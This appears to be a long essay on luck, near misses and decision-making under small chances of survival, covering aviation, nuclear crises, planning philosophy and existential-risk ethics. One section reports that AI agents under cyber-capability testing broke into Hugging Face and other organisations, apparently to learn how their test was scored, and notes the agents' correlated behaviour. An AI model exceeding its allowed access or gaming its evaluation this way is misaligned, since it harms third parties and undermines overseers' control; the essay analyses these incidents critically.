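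On 8 April 2025 an American KC-135 tanker was descending out of cloud towards the Mildenhall air base in Suffolk when it met a glider near Ely. The glider's pilot had switched off its transponder, which reports an aircraft's height and identity, mainly to save the battery. The tanker's collision warning system therefore could not detect the glider. A controller warned the crew about an unidentified radar echo but did not know its height. The aircraft passed within about 50 feet of each other vertically and 0.1 nautical miles (185 metres) horizontally.

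The UK Airprox Board's *Airprox Report No 2025056* examines a near miss between a tanker and a glider. The tanker's pilot reported banking hard to avoid the glider and rated the risk of collision as high. The board used radar and navigation data to conclude that the tanker had turned at or after the closest point, too late to make a difference. The glider's pilot remembered watching a KC-135 climb away and rated the risk as low, but had never seen the tanker that passed just below. The board rated four barriers on the aircraft's side as ineffective: planning, awareness of other traffic, electronic warnings and lookout. It concluded that providence had played a major part, and put the incident in category A.

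The tanker's pilot believed that a barrier had worked. Without the recordings, investigators might have credited a skilful manoeuvre for an escape that was due to luck. Historians of nuclear crises often have only the participants' memories, so it is harder for them to detect when luck has been mistaken for skill or skill for luck.

Luck can play a major part in avoiding a collision even when a collision is unlikely. The Honourable Company of Air Pilots' *Sense and Avoid for RPAS and UAS* (2012) cites a study in which events that respondents classed as category A happened about 400 times as often as mid-air collisions. If every collision begins as a category A event, about one in 400 of these events ends in a collision. Aircraft are small and the sky is large, so they usually miss each other even when nobody acts to avoid a collision.

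That average gives the Ely incident a conditional probability of 0.25%, less than half the score for Davis-Besse in 2002. Yet Davis-Besse still had some barriers that might have worked, while the two aircraft near Ely had almost none. To judge how far an outcome depended on luck, an investigator needs both the conditional probability, which measures how dangerous the situation was, and the list of barriers, which shows whether people deserve credit for the outcome.

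### Breaking nuclear war into steps

The cryptographer Martin Hellman wants analysts to treat nuclear war as the last step of an accident chain, a sequence of failures in which each makes the next possible. His model in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* is the supersonic airliner Concorde, which had a perfect safety record until July 2000. Then a tyre hit debris on the runway and burst, rupturing a fuel tank. The leaking fuel caught fire and the aircraft crashed.

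No Concorde had crashed before, but the first two steps of the accident had already happened on earlier flights. Its tyres had failed between ten and a hundred times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than 10% of those failures had pierced a fuel tank. Analysts could have estimated the probability of the last two steps from fires on other aircraft. Hellman thinks such an analysis might well have led regulators to ground Concorde in time.

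In 2008 he applied the same idea to nuclear deterrence. His first steps were the rate of events that could start a major crisis and the chance that one of them would do so. Next came the chance that the crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon:

Annual risk of nuclear use = initiating events per year × P(crisis | initiating event) × P(nuclear use | crisis)

He has since merged the first two terms into the yearly rate of major crises, because fewer inputs leave less room for error and unconscious bias. He counts one major crisis, over Cuba, in the 66 years from 1955. In 2008 he put the last term between 1% and 50%. With one crisis every 66 years, this gives an annual risk between 0.015% and 0.76%. The uncertainty in the last term alone makes the highest estimate fifty times the lowest.

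Participants in the missile crisis disagree by about as much. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in a hundred. Another adviser, Douglas Dillon, said they had not thought there was any real risk. Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. If he meant nuclear war, his odds would imply an annual risk of 0.5% to 0.76%.

Hellman's current estimate is about 1% a year, meaning somewhere between a third of a percent and 3%. He reaches it by ruling out figures ten times higher and lower. A risk of 10% a year seems too high after 66 years without the use of nuclear weapons. At 0.1% a year, the world could expect to go about a thousand years before a nuclear war became likely. About fifteen major crises would occur in that time at the past rate, and he doubts that the world would survive them all.

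The lower bound depends on the disputed chance that a crisis causes a nuclear war. If that chance were one in three, at least one of the fifteen crises would almost certainly lead to war. If Bundy was right about the danger, the chance of at least one war would be only 14%, and Hellman's argument against a risk of 0.1% or less would fail. His estimate is reasonable given Kennedy's odds, but it can't persuade someone who trusts Bundy's instead.

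Some of the conditional probabilities for individual steps are even rougher. Hellman suggests that the torpedo on submarine B-59 had about a 25% chance of being used, since one of the two officers wanted to use it. This assumes that the disputed account of the captain's order is right. In 1999 a British general in Kosovo refused an American superior's order to confront Russian troops at Pristina airport, telling him, "Sir, I'm not starting World War III for you." Hellman proposes starting with a 50% chance that the British general would have agreed, because one of the two generals thought the risk worth taking. Two generals are a very small and non-random sample.

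The accident chain is useful even without the numbers. On the day a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 over Cuba, another American U-2 got lost over the Arctic and strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American F-102 fighters took off from Alaska to protect it. Because of the crisis, the F-102s carried nuclear air-to-air missiles in place of their usual ones. Scott Sagan observed that the only remaining control over those weapons was the discipline of each pilot. The U-2 got out of Soviet airspace before the fighters met.

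Listing the steps shows two that the Air Force could have prevented in advance. It could have cancelled the U-2's mission when the crisis began, and it could have armed the escorts with conventional missiles. An analyst can identify both changes without estimating the chance that a pilot would have fired. Hellman considers this use of the method at least as important as estimating the risk.

He also explains why engineers' methods don't transfer easily to crises. Crises vary in severity, and people may disagree about which of two was worse, whereas a cooling pump usually either works or doesn't. Human decisions also affect almost every step. He suggests estimating the later steps from war games that ended badly, but a player who orders a nuclear strike in a game knows that nobody will die.

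Hellman's analysis is a chapter of *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2021), edited by James Scouras, a nuclear risk specialist at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. In the book, Scouras reviewed existing estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war and found that they differed widely. He considered them all of "questionable validity" because they relied on intuition or very simple analysis, and he thought it might be impossible to estimate the likelihood precisely enough to be useful. The book therefore compares four approaches: historical case studies, expert judgement, accident chains and the study of complex systems.

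Scouras also warns that people are poor at judging their own uncertainty. Experts who say they are 90% sure that the risk lies within a certain range often make the range too narrow. But if nobody asks for a range, readers may assume the single figure is exact. He still thinks estimating the risk is worthwhile, because governments already base policy on their impressions of it, usually without examining those impressions.

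### An illustration with five near misses

Investigators can use conditional probabilities to measure how much luck a whole record required. In this example, which uses invented figures, they have scored each of a country's five near misses.

| Near miss | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of having survived so far |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 90% |
| Second | 5% | 86% |
| Third | 2% | 84% |
| Fourth | 1% | 83% |
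| Fifth | 1% | 82% |

The final figure comes from multiplying the five chances of survival:

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.82

The country had about an 82% chance of surviving all five, so roughly 18 out of 100 countries in its position would have suffered a catastrophe. That is close to the risk of playing one round of Russian roulette, even though the country's leaders could truthfully say that survival had been likely every time.

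The first incident accounts for more than half of the danger, so investigators with limited time should study it, even if the other four attracted more publicity. Leaving out the last two incidents would have changed the result by less than two percentage points.

The 82% doesn't measure how much of the outcome the country owes to its barriers, because some of it may come from impersonal circumstances, like the size of the sky over Ely. To find out, investigators would have to study each incident the way the NUCLEAR project does.

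Nor does the 82% predict the next five near misses, because the country may since have repaired the faults or become complacent.

### The AI incidents of July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and moved to contain them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

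Around the same time, malicious code from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached an outside maintainer, someone who decides which changes go into a piece of shared software. The maintainer refused it. The barriers in the two cases can be sorted as follows:

| | OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | The AISI test |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | Containment of the test; separation of the agents from each other; prompt detection by OpenAI | Whatever should have kept the code from reaching an outsider |
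| Held | The victim's ability to recognise and disclose an attack; OpenAI's response once it had traced the source | The maintainer's review of proposed changes |
| Nobody had arranged | The agents' choice of victim; their limited aim | The maintainer's being someone who would refuse |

Whether the maintainer's refusal counts as luck depends on whose plan is being examined. Software projects have maintainers partly to reject bad code, so for the project, the refusal was a safeguard that worked. For the people running the test, it was luck, because they had not chosen the maintainer or made the refusal part of their safeguards, and they could not count on the next maintainer to be as careful.

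Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, said OpenAI was lucky in who was hit. OpenAI had not chosen Hugging Face as a safe target. The same intrusion might have done far more harm to a hospital, and an organisation with weaker security might not have noticed it. It was also lucky that the agents were trying to learn how a test was scored, which gave them little reason to destroy anything.

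Anthropic disclosed similar failures on 30 July. Its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Malicious software from one model ran on 15 systems. That number measures the damage, but it is little help in estimating how easily the software could have spread to 15,000.

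No one can give these incidents a score like Davis-Besse's. The NRC knows which systems would have to fail for a broken pipe to damage a reactor's core, and has decades of data on how often they fail. No comparable model exists for the steps from a break-in at a technology company to an existential catastrophe. Several more things would have had to go wrong, so the conditional probability of catastrophe was presumably very small. But the first steps have now happened more than once, much as Concorde's tyres burst repeatedly before one caused a crash.

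### Missing incidents and shared failures

A score for a whole record can include only known incidents. Until 2002, estimates of the danger during the Cuban missile crisis left out the reported order on the submarine B-59. If the imaginary country with five near misses had concealed a sixth with a 25% chance of catastrophe, its true chance of survival would have been 62%, not the 82% calculated from the other five.

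Disputes about a single incident can matter as much. If one historian puts the first near miss at 50% and another puts it at 1%, the chance of surviving all five is 46% by the first estimate and 90% by the second. The Airprox Board avoids such disputes by refusing to speculate, so it has no probability to report. The NRC does estimate probabilities, using a model that other analysts can inspect and plant operators can challenge during a 30-day review. Historians of the Cuban missile crisis have no agreed model, so they can do little more than publish the range of their estimates.

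Barriers that look separate may also share a weakness. Near Ely, switching off one transponder weakened three of the board's barriers: the tanker's warning system couldn't detect the glider, the controller didn't know the glider's height, and the crew therefore got only a vague warning. The 1,200 OpenAI agents, 700 of which joined the attack, are an even clearer example. If each had independently had a 10% chance of joining, about 120 would have joined, and there would have been almost no chance of 700 joining. Either each agent's chance was much higher, or the agents influenced each other. In both cases, adding more agents of the same kind would have been a poor way to catch one that misbehaved.

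Investigators can make a similar mistake with their own estimates. A method that understates the risk of disaster in one incident will probably understate it in the others. If the true chance of disaster in each event of the five-event example was three times the estimate, the country had only a 53% chance of surviving all five.

The number of reports depends on what happens to the people who make them. The study cited by the Honourable Company of Air Pilots found that category A events happened about 40 times as often as people reported them. An analyst who knew that one event in 400 ended in a collision, but counted only reported events, would underestimate the number of collisions by a factor of 40. In aviation, analysts could soon correct this error by counting actual collisions, but nobody can correct an estimate of existential risk that way.

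American reactor operators have a legal duty to report, so silence is riskier for them than for most pilots. But a duty to report doesn't remove every reason to hide. The UK Airprox Board learned that some glider pilots may leave their transponders off for fear of setting off an alert if they forget to change a code near a busy airport. Pilots who do this to avoid blame for a small mistake also disable a barrier against collision. The board recommended that regulators consider giving gliders their own code.

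A rise in reports can therefore be a good sign. The UK Airprox Board was encouraged when reported British incidents rose by about 10% in 2024, because many had probably gone unreported before. AI companies have reasons not to report incidents, since disclosure can bring investigators and drive away customers. In July the victim disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. If the agents had broken into an organisation that didn't notice, or that chose to say nothing, the incident might not have been recorded.

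## Whether a small chance of survival can serve as a plan

Acting on a small chance of survival, calling it a plan and ending the search for something better are separate decisions. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that her illness will kill her, and that one operation has a 10% chance of curing it. If there is no other treatment, she should probably have the operation. But that doesn't mean she should tell her family she has a plan for getting better, or that her doctor should stop looking for another treatment. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagreed about humanity's odds, but both wanted people to keep trying to improve them.

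### Planning on what one thinks unlikely

The most influential account of planning comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, in *Two Faces of Intention* and later work. He calls people "planning creatures", who settle in advance what they will do and then fit other decisions around it. Someone who intends to fly to Rome on Friday books a hotel there and turns down a dinner at home that night. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), Bratman thinks planning works best if people's intentions are consistent with each other and with their beliefs, if they also intend the steps their aims require, and if they don't keep reconsidering what they have decided.

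A small chance of success fits this picture badly. The Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* observes that few philosophers would say someone with a one-in-a-million chance of winning a lottery intends to win it. Marušić and Schwenkler go further in *Intending is Believing*, arguing that intending to do something is believing, on the basis of practical reasoning, that one will do it. On their view, the patient can intend to have the operation, but she can't intend to be cured by it if she thinks it will probably fail. Bratman is more lenient, allowing that someone may sensibly attempt two things while knowing that they can't both succeed. He describes that person as intending to try each of them.

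Richard Holton thought such cases called for a new idea, the partial intention. His example, quoted in Archer's *Do We Need Partial Intentions?*, is a cyclist with badly overdue library books. The cyclist means to return them on the way home but will quite likely forget, so the cyclist also packs a laptop to renew them online. Holton calls an intention partial if it comes with at least one other intention that serves the same end, so the cyclist partially intends both to return the books and to renew them.

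Archer thinks ordinary intentions are enough, as long as they are intentions to try. Ginet, in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, a review of Holton's book of that name, prefers conditional intentions to return the books if the cyclist remembers and to renew them if not. Archer objects to one conditional analysis because "renew them if I don't return them" is logically the same as "return or renew them", so someone who already intends to return the books would have no reason to pack the laptop. Ginet's version seems to avoid this problem because both intentions depend on whether the cyclist remembers, which the cyclist doesn't yet know.

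For existential risk it hardly matters who is right, because all of them want an account on which the cyclist carries both the books and the laptop. By Holton's definition, a company can partially intend to make superintelligence safe by one method only if it is also preparing another. A company whose only method has a 10% chance of working is making an attempt, and calling it a plan overstates it.

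The word "plan" matters because other people rely on plans. Holton (2009), in the lecture notes *Velleman on Intention*, raises the worry that intentions can't easily help people coordinate unless people generally believe they will do what they intend. If the patient says she has a plan for getting better, her brother may not arrange to look after her children. She wouldn't mislead anyone if she said she was having an operation that would probably not work. Similarly, if a company says it has a plan for superintelligence, a government may not prepare for the company to fail.

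Yudkowsky's warning that several assumptions may not all hold, even if each is likely, also applies to intentions. In *A preface paradox for intention*, Goldstein (2016) argues that intentions raise a problem similar to that of a historian who believes each claim in her book but concedes in the preface that at least one must be false. People making a long plan can reasonably intend every step while expecting at least one to fail.

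### When to keep looking

Bratman's planners benefit from leaving a decision alone once they have made it, but they benefit less when the decision will probably turn out badly. Suppose the patient's doctor could spend a year looking for a better treatment. The delay would lower the operation's chance of success by one percentage point, and the search would have a 20% chance of finding a treatment that works 40% of the time. If the operation has a 10% chance now, searching first raises the patient's overall chance to

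(0.2 × 40%) + (0.8 × 9%) = 15.2%

If the operation had a 90% chance of success now, the search would be a mistake, since she would choose the operation whatever the doctor found, and waiting would lower her chance by one percentage point. With the 10% operation, searching is still slightly better even if the delay lowers the operation's chance of success from 10% to 3%. A small chance of success is therefore a reason to keep searching as long as there is time to use the results.

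### What a plan needs

People who plan around a small chance of survival need to name their favourable assumptions so that others can judge how far to rely on the plan. They also need to decide in advance which signs would show that an assumption is failing, so that they know when to reconsider, and to have a fallback they can still use when those signs appear.

James Dewar and others at RAND, an American research organisation, used similar elements in a method called assumption-based planning. Planners list the assumptions that would ruin the plan if false, and choose "signposts" to watch for. They then act to make the assumptions more likely to hold, and separately prepare in case any of them fail.

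A crew adrift in a lifeboat shows how these requirements fit together. The crew think there is a 10% chance that they are near a shipping lane. If they only wait for a ship, they are relying on luck. They have a plan if they agree that three nights without a ship's lights mean they are probably outside the lane, and that they will then row for an island two days away. They also have to save enough water for the rowing while they wait, because they can't use this fallback without it.

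Warning signs are especially hard to arrange for existential risks because they have to come before the irreversible step. If a company can find out whether its alignment method works on superintelligence only by switching one on, evidence of failure may come too late for anyone to act on. The company would need an earlier sign, such as the method failing on weaker systems, and an agreement to stop if it saw one.

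### Two projects

A foundation can fund one of two research projects. Project A helps only in a world that the foundation thinks 10% likely, but there it raises humanity's chance of survival by 50 percentage points. Project B helps in a world that is 60% likely, and raises the chance there by 5 points. The gain from each project is

Project A: 0.10 × 50 = 5 points

Project B: 0.60 × 5 = 3 points

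The foundation should fund A, although A will probably achieve nothing. This doesn't justify assuming that A's world is the real one. If the probability of that world falls below 6%, A's expected gain drops below 3 points and B becomes the better choice. Researchers who have spent years acting as if the probability were 100% are unlikely to notice when it drops from 10% to 5%.

If the foundation has overestimated the gains in both worlds by the same factor, A is still better. The comparison changes only if long shots attract more wishful thinking than modest projects do. That seems likely, because a long shot needs an exciting story to win funding.

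Project A might also do harm when its assumption is false, perhaps by helping companies build dangerous systems sooner. If A lowers the chance of survival by more than about 2.2 points in the other 90% of cases, B is better. If the reduction is more than about 5.6 points, A is worse than doing nothing. People who propose a desperate measure therefore have to estimate its effects when it fails as well as when it works.

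The foundation may do better to find out which world is real before choosing a project. Suppose the two favourable worlds cannot both be real, and a quick study could identify the right one. The foundation would then fund A when A helps and B when B helps, for an expected gain of 5 + 3 = 8 points, which is 3 more than A offers by itself.

### Where effort counts for most

Project A's 50 points are easier to believe in some circumstances than in others. The usual model of how effort affects success is the logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S:

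p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the probability of survival and x is the logarithm of the odds of survival, or log-odds. Yudkowsky uses x to measure dignity, which rises as people do more good work. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) explains that log-odds stretch out the probabilities near zero and one, where a small difference can matter more than it appears.

An S-shaped curve arises when success depends on passing a threshold whose exact position is unknown. A little more research on a problem will almost never make the difference if the total is far below the likely threshold, or if it is so far above that humanity would have survived anyway. Extra work is most likely to change the outcome when success and failure are about equally likely. The table shows what happens when a project doubles the odds of survival from different starting points.

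| Chance of survival before | Chance after the odds double | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

The curve explains a common misunderstanding between optimists and pessimists. One researcher thinks a new method would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10%, and another thinks it would cut the risk from 99% to 98%. Both think it would roughly double the odds of survival. They disagree about how much danger there was to begin with, though they may appear to disagree about whether the method is any good.

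MIRI's dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* gives a reason to expect a start near the bottom of the curve. Its security expert takes a project much more seriously when the system is so new that its builders have to invent their own best practices. *Existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that money might achieve little until a certain amount of high-quality research exists, and a great deal just after that. If so, a small field should not conclude from disappointing early years that more effort would be wasted.

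A 50% estimate may also conceal two very different situations. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* considers what fraction of millions of civilisations like ours would flourish if they survived. In a "middling" case, many of them could go either way, while in a "polarised" case, nearly all flourish or nearly none do, and an observer doesn't know which. The same distinction matters for survival. If every civilisation has an even chance of surviving, doubling the odds raises that chance by 16.7 percentage points. If the true chance is equally likely to be 1% or 99%, doubling the odds raises it by only about 0.7 points on average, though the observer's estimate is 50% in both cases.

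Log-odds are a good measure of progress but a bad goal. A coin toss between a 0.1% and a 1% chance of survival gives a 0.55% chance overall, which is better than a guaranteed 0.5% for anyone who wants to survive. But the coin toss has lower average log-odds, so someone trying to maximise Yudkowsky's dignity points on average would turn it down.

### Four rules for choosing

Both projects raised the chance of survival, so the foundation only had to ask which raised it more. Choices about dangerous technology usually involve benefits besides survival. This table gives invented figures for a society deciding whether to build a powerful technology. The best future has a value of 100, and an existential catastrophe has a value of zero.

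| Policy | Chance of existential catastrophe | Value if there is no catastrophe | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build at once | 10% | 100 | 90 |
| Build slowly, with safeguards | 2% | 90 | 88.2 |
| Never build | 1% | 60 | 59.4 |

Maximising expected value would mean building at once. This rule has the advantage of using all the information in the table, but its answer depends heavily on the value given to a catastrophe. If the catastrophe involved enough suffering to count as −30, building slowly would be slightly better. The rule also does not account for who bears the risk.

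Bostrom's maxipok rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he offered it as a rule of thumb, since people have other moral aims. In this case, it favours never building the technology. Maxipok is useful when almost everything of value depends on survival, because people don't have to estimate how good the future would be. But it treats all OK outcomes as equally good, and it can be hard to decide which outcomes count as OK. If a society that never built the technology would permanently be worth only 40, it would have lost most of its potential, which is itself an existential catastrophe. Maxipok would then favour building slowly.

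Maximin is the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome. The worst outcome is the same for all three policies, so under this rule a 1% risk is no better than a 10% risk. Bostrom objected more generally that some risk of extinction always remains, so a follower of maximin would have to choose whatever is best assuming extinction is coming. He thought this would mean partying as if there were no tomorrow. Maximin makes more sense when one option removes the possibility of disaster, as when a family keeps its savings in a bank instead of gambling with them.

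A cap on the chance of ruin works like the tolerability limits in engineering. If the society rejects every policy with more than a 3% risk of catastrophe and then picks the best of the rest, it will build slowly. This seems the most reasonable answer in the example, but the cap has to cover the total risk over time, because small risks add up when a society keeps taking them. The cap is also no help when every option exceeds it. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's view of AI would be in that position, and would still need a rule like maxipok to choose between a 95% and a 90% chance of ruin.

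The cap therefore works best as a limit on creating new dangers, and maxipok as a guide to reducing existing ones. Both still require estimates and can give wrong answers if the estimates are wrong.

### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Maximizing expected value leads to strange results when the stakes can grow without limit. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed man asks a passer-by for his wallet and promises to use magic to do an enormous amount of good in return. The passer-by thinks the man is almost certainly lying. But the man can keep promising more, until even a minuscule chance that he is honest gives handing over the wallet the higher expected value. Philosophers call a theory "fanatical" if it ranks even a tiny chance of a large enough good above any certain benefit.

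Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024) that avoiding fanaticism is harder than it looks. They imagine a dying person who has been granted one more year of happy life. The devil offers to replace it with a 99.9% chance of ten years, which looks like a good trade. He then offers a hundred years for a further 0.1% cut in the probability, and so on. After 50,000 trades, the person will almost certainly die that night, with about a 1 in 5 × 10²¹ chance of living for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years.

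Beckstead and Thomas call someone who accepts every trade reckless, and someone who stops at any point timid, because stopping means refusing a vastly larger reward to avoid a very slight increase in risk. The third option is to say that each trade is an improvement but the last ticket is worse than the first, which means denying that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. They regard all three positions as unpalatable.

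Hayden Wilkinson concludes in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) that recklessness is the least bad option. He argues that someone who rejects fanaticism must sometimes make a judgement they know they would reverse if they learned more, no matter what they learned. Bradley Monton instead defends treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon suggested ignoring any probability below 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day.

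Someone who ignores small probabilities can refuse the mugger, but this approach causes trouble when many people each make a small contribution. Suppose 10,000 researchers each raise humanity's chance of survival by 1 in 100,000, for a total of ten percentage points. If each followed Buffon and treated their own contribution as zero, none of them would do the work. Anyone who uses a threshold therefore has to apply it to the joint effort, and it is often unclear who is part of that effort.

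Wilkinson and Monton would both act on a 10% chance of survival, as would almost everyone else. Their dispute becomes relevant when someone defends a project by citing a one-in-a-trillion chance that it will secure a future with trillions of trillions of people. The project's expected value then depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody can estimate, and it seems reasonable to give the result little weight, even if no one has found a neat theory that justifies doing so.

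### Price's low bar

A related question is how small a chance of disaster must be before people can safely ignore it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) argues that the worse the disaster would be, the smaller that chance must be. Huw Price, a philosopher who helped to run the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, wanted a slogan for this principle as familiar as "correlation is not causation". He thought the editors of *Nature* had missed the principle when they dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering in a 2023 editorial.

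Price borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room accepts many false alarms about heart attacks so that it misses very few real ones, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go free so that it convicts few innocent ones. Each sets the burden of proof to avoid the worse mistake. By the same reasoning, Price says, someone who wants to set aside an existential risk needs a much stronger case than someone who wants to investigate it.

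Before the launch of Challenger, NASA officials asked for proof that it was unsafe, when they should have required proof that it was safe. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that supplied the O-rings, had warned of a catastrophe in a memo six months earlier. The day before the launch, he and his colleagues argued for hours that the cold made it too dangerous, and the company at first recommended a delay. According to Boisjoly, one NASA official said he was "appalled" by this recommendation, and another asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. The company's managers then overruled their engineers.

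Price considers the objection that his principle would forbid almost anything if someone claimed that the possible disaster was large enough. He accepts that the worry is reasonable and gives two answers. The first is that, in practice, people have to consider the expertise of whoever raises the alarm, which lets them dismiss claims like the mugger's in Pascal's mugging. The second is that the objection doesn't currently apply to AI, because leading scientists in the field put the probability of disaster far above the tiny probabilities that make Pascal's mugging a puzzle.

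Price's second answer is the stronger one. Expertise doesn't help when qualified physicists give a tiny but real probability, as they did for the Brookhaven collider, and he has no general rule for such cases. He does suggest that the risk from AI should be no higher than that of a serious accident on a commercial flight, about 1 in 10 million. But he doesn't explain whether one flight corresponds to one AI system or to all of them together.

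The principle is most convincing as a rule about what to investigate. Investigation usually takes few resources compared with what an existential catastrophe would destroy, so even a small chance of catastrophe can justify it. Giving up a technology may mean losing a great deal, including lives it would have saved, so that decision also requires an estimate of those losses.

### If the danger never recedes

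Arguments for acting on small chances often rely on the huge number of people who might live in the future. David Thorstad argues in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that pessimists about existential risk can't easily use this argument. If the risk is high and will stay high, humanity is likely to die out before long even if it survives this century, so most of those people would probably never live.

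Let r be the risk of extinction in each century, and count every century that humanity gets through as worth one unit. If r never changes, the expected number of centuries ahead is

(1 − r) / r

At a constant existential risk of 20% a century, the expected number of centuries humanity survives is four. Eliminating this century's risk, but none of the later risk, would raise that number to five. At a risk of 1% a century, doing so would raise it from 99 to 100. The gain is one century in both cases, so a higher risk doesn't make it more valuable to eliminate this century's share.

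Pessimists can avoid this conclusion if they think humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period. In every row of the table, the risk this century is 20%, and a project cuts it to 10%. The rows differ only in the risk after this century.

| Risk in each later century | Expected gain from the project |
|---|---|
| 20% | Half a century |
| 1% | 10 centuries |
| 0.01% | 1,000 centuries |

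The value of acting now therefore depends mostly on what happens later. *Existential Risk and Growth* gives one reason for hope, an economic model in which the risk may rise as a society grows richer and then fall, as some kinds of pollution do. But in the same model, if growth increases the danger too strongly and research gives rapidly diminishing returns, nobody can avert an eventual catastrophe.

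Nobody knows which of these is right, which weakens Thorstad's argument considerably. A comment on the forum post *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?* suggests treating the risk as unknown and revising it as humanity survives. Suppose the later risk has a 1% chance of being 0.01% a century and otherwise stays at 20%. The project's expected gain is then about ten and a half centuries, more than twenty times what it would be if the risk were certain to stay high. Nearly all of this gain comes from the 1% possibility, so readers who distrust small probabilities may not be persuaded, and could reasonably ask for evidence that later generations will be much safer.

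*Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* argues that the effects of preventing extinction would probably fade, as the measurable effects of health and development work do within years or decades. The comparison is weak because a village that misses out on medicine this year can get it later, but no one can help a species once it is extinct.

Thorstad's argument doesn't weaken the case for protecting people alive now. With eight billion people, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average, whatever happens in the next century. He concludes that pessimism alone doesn't make this century's survival astronomically valuable, but it is still as valuable as any other way of saving that many lives.

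### Gambling with other people's lives

The patient with a 10% chance can decide about the operation for herself, but nobody can obtain the consent of eight billion people, let alone those who haven't been born. Regulators already consider consent and benefit when they set limits on risk. The British limit for workers, who are paid to accept the danger, is ten times higher than the limit for the public.

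Consent matters less when the danger already exists and acting on the small chance makes nobody worse off. If an asteroid were about to destroy the Earth and a rocket had a 10% chance of diverting it, launching the rocket would not gamble with anyone's life, because everyone would otherwise die. By contrast, a company that builds a superintelligence with a 10% chance of killing everyone puts at risk people who would otherwise have lived. Those people might also share in the benefits, but they have had no say in whether the benefits are worth the risk, and the company's owners will gain far more than most of them.

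AI companies can reply that somebody else will build it anyway. If the risk is 40% without a careful company in the race and 35% with one, joining the race makes everyone safer. This is a serious argument, but it depends on an estimate of what the others would do, and the company has a financial interest in that estimate. Every competitor can make the same argument. Three companies might each correctly believe that quitting on its own would change little, while all three could greatly reduce the danger by stopping together. An offer to stop if the others do would be some evidence that a company means what it says.

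The political scientist Matthew Rendall thinks nuclear deterrence is similarly unfair between generations. In *Nuclear Weapons and Intergenerational Exploitation* (2007), he considers the common defence that nuclear weapons make war between great powers rarer, though much worse if deterrence fails. Even if that is true, he argues, the people who enjoy the peace are mostly not those who will suffer for it. In *Nuclear War as a Predictable Surprise* (2022), he calls deterrence a "front-loaded good" because its benefits go disproportionately to the generations living now and soon, while much of the expected harm falls in the distant future.

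At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, a nuclear war has about a 3% chance of happening in the next thirty years. It would almost certainly happen eventually, so about 97% of the danger lies after those thirty years. Today's voters might accept a 3% risk in return for thirty years without a great-power war. Their children would face the same choice, and could also find it sensible to leave the problem to somebody else.

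A defender of deterrence can answer that each later generation also gets a 97% chance of thirty years' peace, and could disarm if it thought the bargain was a bad one. This is a fair reply for generations that live before the war, but not for people who live in the ruins or who would have lived if the war hadn't happened, because they bear the losses for a peace that only their predecessors enjoyed.

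The arrangement is less unfair if the yearly risk falls. In Garwin's example, where it drops by a fifth each year, more than 99% of the total risk comes in the first thirty years. The people who keep the weapons would then bear nearly all of the risk, and their grandchildren would face very little.

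## What it takes to replace luck with protection

Garwin supposed that the risk of nuclear war falls by a fifth every year. Risks seldom fall like that unless somebody pays to detect the danger, to put independent barriers in its way, and to recover if the barriers fail. The money usually has to come from something people want sooner.

### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide humanity's defences into three layers. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps enough people alive to rebuild if it does. The probability that a particular danger causes extinction is

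p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the danger causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the probability that the global catastrophe ends in extinction.

Suppose that for some engineered disease c is 20%, g is 50% and e is 1%. The risk of extinction is then 0.1%, and halving any of the three numbers would halve it. If extinction were all that mattered, a food stockpile that cut e from 1% to 0.5% would do more good than a vaccine programme that cut g from 50% to 40%. The vaccine programme would remove only a fifth of the risk, despite making the larger change in percentage points.

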